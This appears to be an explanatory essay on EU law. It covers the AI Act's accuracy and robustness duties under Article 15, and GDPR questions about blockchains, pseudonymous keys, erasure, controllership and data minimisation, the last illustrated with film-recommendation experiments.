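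The Act also sets different levels of protection, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty is stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over their own systems than over attackers. Even so, the duty isn't absolute. The Act takes account of the state of the art, calls for providers to balance the requirements against each other, and allows some risk to remain.

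Article 15 also requires measures against "AI-specific vulnerabilities" but doesn't define them. The authors suggest asking whether a vulnerability would disappear if the provider replaced the AI model with fixed rules written by people. If it would, it is AI-specific. By this test, corrupted training data is AI-specific and a stolen administrator password isn't.

A more practical difficulty is that Article 15 applies to systems, while researchers mostly study models. Besides its model, a diagnostic system has a scanner, a database, a user interface and software that prepares the images. Nolte and colleagues think the provider has to assess each component and then combine the results. This seems hard to do reliably, since components that work well separately can fail together. For instance, a model may cope with blurred images but still miss a tumour if the preparation software sharpens them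 in a way that hides it.

### Choosing the measure

Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data. A smaller drop means a more robust model. But Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust on one measure of accuracy than on another.

In an invented example, two systems look for a disease in X-rays of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are sick. They perform equally well until the hospital replaces its X-ray machine.

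| | Sick people found (of 100) | False alarms (among 900 healthy people) | Correct results overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, old machine | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| System A, new machine | 60 | 70 | 89% |
| System B, new machine | 88 | 168 | 82% |

System A's share of correct results falls by one percentage point and System B's falls by eight, so A looks more robust by that measure. But the share of sick people found falls by 30 points for A and only two for B. Most hospitals would probably prefer B, unless they couldn't handle the extra false alarms.

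Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as letting the provider choose the metric. System A's seller would presumably report the share of correct results. The bank's explanations raise the same problem, because the party with something to gain picks the measure. Nolte and colleagues mention the risk of "robustness hacking" as a subject for future research and want standards to set out how providers should choose. The Act's documentation rules already help a little, since they require accuracy figures both overall and for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used.

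The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but it defines neither term. Researchers might measure consistency by how much accuracy varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and a system can be inaccurate with very little variation. "Lifecycle" could mean only the time a system is in use, or it could include design and development. Nolte and colleagues suggest that providers may have to consider Article 15 while they design a system, even if they don't have to meet its requirements until later.

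Feedback loops make consistency harder. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a model that keeps learning from its own approvals may never get the data showing that it was wrong to refuse a certain group. Article 15 explicitly requires providers to address these loops in systems that continue to learn after release. A model that doesn't change can also have this problem if its decisions change the people it assesses. Nolte and colleagues argue that the general accuracy requirement may apply in that case.

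### General-purpose models and the missing standards

Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but no provision of the Act explicitly requires these models to be robust against accidents. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the complex political negotiations over the Act, particularly over these models. They cite research showing that large models also perform worse when their inputs differ from their training data. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because providers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which presumably include sufficiently serious accidental failures. And if a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, the whole system has to comply with Article 15.

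It is also unclear whether the "adequate" protection required by Article 55 is weaker than the "appropriate" protection required by Article 15. A deliberate difference is unlikely, because the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use the same word in both articles. In English, though, "adequate" might be the weaker term, since something can be adequate by just meeting a minimum.

Nolte and colleagues leave many of these questions to Commission guidelines and harmonised standards, but the standards for robustness and cybersecurity are among those still missing in late 2026. They don't expect standards to set the balance between accuracy and robustness in any case, so providers will have to choose it themselves and document their reasons. They also think that evaluating a whole system requires experts in machine learning, engineering and human-computer interaction. The X-ray example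 would also require doctors to judge how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more sick person, because lawyers can't determine that from the word "appropriate".

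## Personal data, blockchains and data minimisation under the GDPR

The GDPR also relies on terms that engineers have to make testable. It applies to data that someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to trace to a person, and a controller may use only the data "necessary" for its purpose. Finck studied the first term mainly through blockchains and the second through film recommendations.

### A coffee on the blockchain

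A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, store and keep synchronised. New records go into a block, and each block contains a hash of the previous one, a short string computed from that block's contents. Altering an old block changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other nodes detect the mismatch. Records are therefore easy to add but very hard to remove. Anyone can run a node on a public, permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin's and read everything on it, while a company or consortium decides who takes part in a permissioned one.

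Finck published an article on blockchains and the GDPR in 2018 and a longer study, *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation*, for the European Parliamentary Research Service in 2019. In one of the study's examples, a woman pays for a coffee in a cryptocurrency while a friend watches. The ledger shows the amount, the time and her public key, a string of letters and numbers that works like an account number. The friend can look up the payment and learn her key. If she always uses the same key, he can also trace all her other payments.

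Finck concludes that a key like this is personal data. It is pseudonymous, because it identifies the woman only when combined with other information, but pseudonymous data are still personal under the GDPR. Others besides the friend can make the connection. Currency exchanges have to check their customers' identities under money-laundering rules, researchers have traced keys to IP addresses, and police forces have used keys to identify suspects. A bank's key for settling its own accounts is not personal data, since the GDPR protects only natural persons.

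Hashing data does not necessarily make it anonymous, although developers often assume it does. Suppose the café puts a hash of each customer's name on the ledger for a loyalty scheme. Nobody can calculate the name from the hash, but the same name always produces the same hash, so anyone who suspects that the woman is a customer can hash her name and look for a match. Finck cites the computer scientist Edward Felten's remark that a computer could hash every possible US social security number, about a billion of them, in less time than it takes to make a cup of coffee. Adding a secret key to the input makes guessing much harder, but Finck thinks the hash remains personal data without further safeguards, because other information may still identify the person.

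The French data protection authority, CNIL, suggested that someone who buys or sells bitcoin privately falls under the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities. Finck doubts this because the EU's Court of Justice has refused the exemption to people who make data available to an indefinite number of others, as anyone who uses a public ledger does.

### Identifiable to whom?

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering cost, time and technology. Data can therefore be anonymous even if a small risk of identification remains. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that advised on data protection before the GDPR, was stricter. It wrote in a 2014 opinion that anonymisation must irreversibly prevent identification, although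 it also accepted a remaining risk if nobody is reasonably likely to exploit it.

Finck and Pallas (2019) examined this disagreement from legal and computer science perspectives in *They Who Must Not Be Identified*. After two case studies of personal data on blockchains, they concluded that anonymisation always leaves some risk. If they are right, nobody can meet the strict standard, which is a good reason to prefer the recital's standard.

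The recital's test is hard to apply to a ledger that is meant to last forever. The Working Party thought that a controller who stores data for ten years should consider whether somebody could identify the person in the ninth year. In her study for the Parliament, Finck says one could argue that all data on a permanent ledger are personal, because nobody can predict what technology will make possible. This argument seems too broad, since it would apply equally to weather records in a permanent archive.

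It was also unclear whose ability to identify a person makes data personal. In *Breyer* (2016), German federal authorities stored the IP addresses of visitors to their websites, but only the visitors' internet providers could link the addresses to names. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the authorities too, because they had legal means of obtaining the names, for instance after a cyberattack. Finck found that lawyers could read the case to mean either that only the controller's own means of identification count, or that data are personal for everyone as soon as anyone can identify the person.

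The Court largely settled this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list of names. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal for everyone in every case, so the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. They remained personal data for the Board, which kept the list. The Court also held that the Board's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on the Board's position when it collected the data, not on Deloitte's. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data is the same as the GDPR's.

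The judgment helps a company that receives only coded data, but it helps much less with a public blockchain, because the exchange that knows the coffee drinker's name can read the same ledger as everyone else. In a 2023 case on vehicle identification numbers, the Court had already said that data can be personal indirectly for a company that makes them available to someone who can identify the person. That reasoning would probably apply to a café that puts a customer's key on a public ledger.

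In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The change is part of a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI that is now law. In *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, Rijo (2026) describes the whole package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. Korff had objected to the relative view in a consultation reply because it could let companies freely disclose pseudonymised data to others.

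Member states apparently had doubts as well. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they agreed a common position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, so the wording that the Court interpreted in 2025 may survive. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have made more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

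### Who answers for the ledger

To exercise her rights, the coffee drinker needs to identify a controller. On a permissioned blockchain, this is usually the company or consortium that set it up. On a public one, Finck thinks software developers and miners are probably not controllers. Developers only propose updates, and others decide whether to run them. Miners, who add new blocks in return for a reward, choose their software but not the purpose of anyone's payment. Scholars disagree about whether nodes are controllers. Finck sees users as the strongest candidates, because they decide to make a payment and to use this blockchain for it.

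This conclusion rests largely on the Court's broad reading of "controller". In 2018 it held that a German educational institution with a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for its visitors' data, although the institution saw only anonymised statistics. By analogy, a café that accepts payments on a blockchain for its own business is a controller of its customers' keys. Finck accepts the analogy but warns that it moves responsibility from the people who design a technology to those who use it, who may have no alternative and may lack the expertise to judge it.

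The customer also chose to pay this way, so she might be the controller of her own data. Some lawyers think this is obviously possible. Finck is sceptical, because the GDPR is meant to give people rights against more powerful organisations, and a person who is her own controller has nobody to exercise them against. Finck returned to the question in a 2019 article with Lilian Edwards, Michael Veale and Nicolo Zingales.

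The Court narrowed its approach slightly in *Fashion ID*, decided in the same month that Finck finished her study. A shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was responsible for collecting visitors' data and passing them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook then did with them. The café could similarly argue that it is responsible for putting the payment on the ledger but not for what thousands of nodes do next. That would be fairer to the café, but it might leave the customer with nobody to hold responsible for the rest. Finck returned to controllership in "Cobwebs of Control" (2021), an article about what its subtitle calls the "two imaginations" of the controller in EU law.

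### Erasing a payment

Suppose the customer asks the café to erase her data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her this right only on certain grounds, for example if the café no longer needs the data. The café can refuse for as long as tax law requires it to keep its receipts. Even if she is entitled to erasure, the café can't remove a block from other people's computers.

The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so it is not clear that data must be destroyed to be erased. Finck collected several possible meanings. The Court of Justice once equated erasing an exam script with destroying it, but in *Google Spain* Google only had to remove a newspaper article from its search results. The Austrian data protection authority has accepted anonymisation as a form of erasure. CNIL, the French authority, suggested that the controller of a hash made with a secret key could delete the key and the underlying information,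 so that the hash on the ledger could no longer be traced to that information.

Designers can avoid much of the problem by storing personal data in an ordinary database and putting only a hash on the blockchain, as Finck had already recommended in 2018. The café could then delete a customer's loyalty record, although the legal status of the remaining hash would still be uncertain. This doesn't help with the payment itself, because public keys have to stay on the ledger, but the café could delete its own note of whose key it was. The customer could also approach the websites that people use to search a blockchain, much as the claimant in *Google Spain* went to Google instead of the newspaper.

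In her study, Finck advised the Parliament against revising the GDPR because it consists of general principles meant to suit any technology and to last. She gave it three policy options instead. Regulators could publish guidance on blockchains and anonymisation, the EU could encourage codes of conduct and certification, and it could fund research into blockchains that comply by design. Guidance would also help with other technologies, where terms like "erasure" and "controller" were unclear too.

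The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, did not publish draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation until April 2025. In them, the Board advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles, and says that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the law. If the designers made no provision for erasure, compliance might require deleting the whole blockchain, and it is hard to see who could delete a public one. The Board had planned guidelines on anonymisation for July 2026, according to Hannes Snellman's *When does data stop being personal data*.

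### Smart contracts and the reach of the law

Some blockchains also run programs, known as smart contracts. An insurer could use one to pay passengers automatically when their flight is late. In a 2019 article, Finck examined such programs as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The right to human intervention under that article is hard to reconcile with a program designed to prevent interference. But if the program wrongly refused a passenger money, the insurer could review her claim outside the blockchain and send a payment itself.

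Her 2018 book, *Blockchain Regulation and Governance in Europe*, deals with the wider question of whether the law can govern a technology with no central operator. Finck argues that it can, because regulators can still reach the people and companies around a blockchain. She favours co-regulation, in which public authorities and industry develop rules together. Her argument is most convincing for exchanges, which need bank accounts and customers, and weaker for programs that keep running after their developers have left.

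### How many film ratings are necessary?

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a purpose. A film service could run without personal data by showing everyone the same list. It collects ratings to improve its recommendations, so it is hard to tell how many are necessary. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Finck and the computer scientists Asia Biega, Peter Potash, Hal Daumé III and Fernando Diaz argue that an aim like "improving user experience" is too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR. They propose tying the purpose to a measure of performance instead.

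They define data minimisation in two ways. Under global minimisation, a service uses the smallest number of ratings per user that keeps the average loss of quality within a chosen limit. Under per-user minimisation, the loss must stay within that limit for every user.

The main experiment used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The researchers selected about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films, which gave them 170,000 ratings of 20,000 films. They gave the system all the ratings from 70% of these people and only a few from each of the others. A nearest-neighbour algorithm predicted ratings from those of people with similar tastes, while a matrix factorisation algorithm represented each person and film with 30 numbers learned from the data. The errors below are root mean squared errors, on a scale from half a star to five stars, for ratings the researchers picked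 at random.

| Ratings used per person | Average share withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| All | none | 0.915 | 0.818 |

When the data about these people was cut by 90%, to seven ratings each, matrix factorisation lost only 0.025 stars of accuracy. Nearest neighbours lost about four times as much. Accuracy also depended on which ratings were used. When the researchers gave matrix factorisation only people's favourite films, its error rose from 0.886 with one film to 0.999 with 15, probably because adding more favourites made the data less representative of their taste. On a second dataset, of places that people had rated on Google, the two algorithms performed about equally well with less data.

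The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the system still had complete data on most users. Errors also look small because 61% of ratings are 3, 3.5 or 4 stars. Matrix factorisation ranked films just as well with one rating per person as with all of them. It may have relied largely on which films people generally like, in which case the service hardly needed these users' data. That would strengthen the legal case for collecting less, but it is little guide to services that depend more on personal taste.

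### Uneven losses

The average also hid large differences in how much accuracy each person lost, so a service could withhold less data if it had to protect every user. Losses varied most among people with few ratings or unusual tastes, but the characteristics the researchers measured explained little of the variation, and never more than about 10% for nearest neighbours.

Biega and colleagues also found that people whose recommendations had small errors at first tended to lose more accuracy when data was minimised. Small errors mean good service, so this seems to suggest that minimisation harms well-served users most, although Biega and colleagues take it as a sign that underserved users are harmed most. They also worry that minorities may have to reveal more to get equally good recommendations, which is plausible, but they didn't test it on demographic groups.

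Using less data didn't make people anonymous either. Even when the researchers kept only three random ratings per person, someone who knew about two of them could typically pick out that person's profile. A service also can't measure what it loses by having less data unless it collects the data first.

As a test of technology, the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since both algorithms were already old in 2020. Later work has tried to make minimisation more practical. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, describe a method by Shanmugam and colleagues that predicts when more data will stop being worth collecting, and one by Goldsteen and colleagues that reduces the detail in the data given to a finished model. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) applies the principle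 to data access, so that an insurer would typically get less detail than a university research group.

### Purposes that change

A service could easily comply with data minimisation if it could choose its purpose after collecting the data. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation therefore requires controllers to specify their purposes in advance and not to use the data in incompatible ways. A film service that collected ratings for its recommendations couldn't simply use them to guess subscribers' political views for advertisers. Critics think the principle is outdated because the value of big data often lies in unexpected uses. For instance, recordings from voice assistants might help to predict illness.

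Biega and Finck reply that both principles are still useful, and that less data can even improve a system by reducing noise. They cite studies of search, translation and image recognition in which each additional batch of data helped less than the last. These studies show that companies could often manage with less data, but not that the extra data are useless. A company that competes on small improvements will still call them necessary. Biega and Finck think the main obstacles are that engineers lack concrete guidelines, that removing someone's data from a trained model is expensive, and that regulators don't enforce the law enough. Collecting less can also conflict with fairness, since a company may need sensitive data to check whether its system discriminates.

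The second Digital Omnibus may weaken these principles in practice. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states' position would open up personal data for AI training. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the proposal would also define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. The GDPR already treats research as compatible with the purpose for which a controller first collected the data, if there are safeguards. If the definition is broad enough to cover commercial AI development, a company could reuse its customers' data for a new model without having named that purpose when it collected the data.
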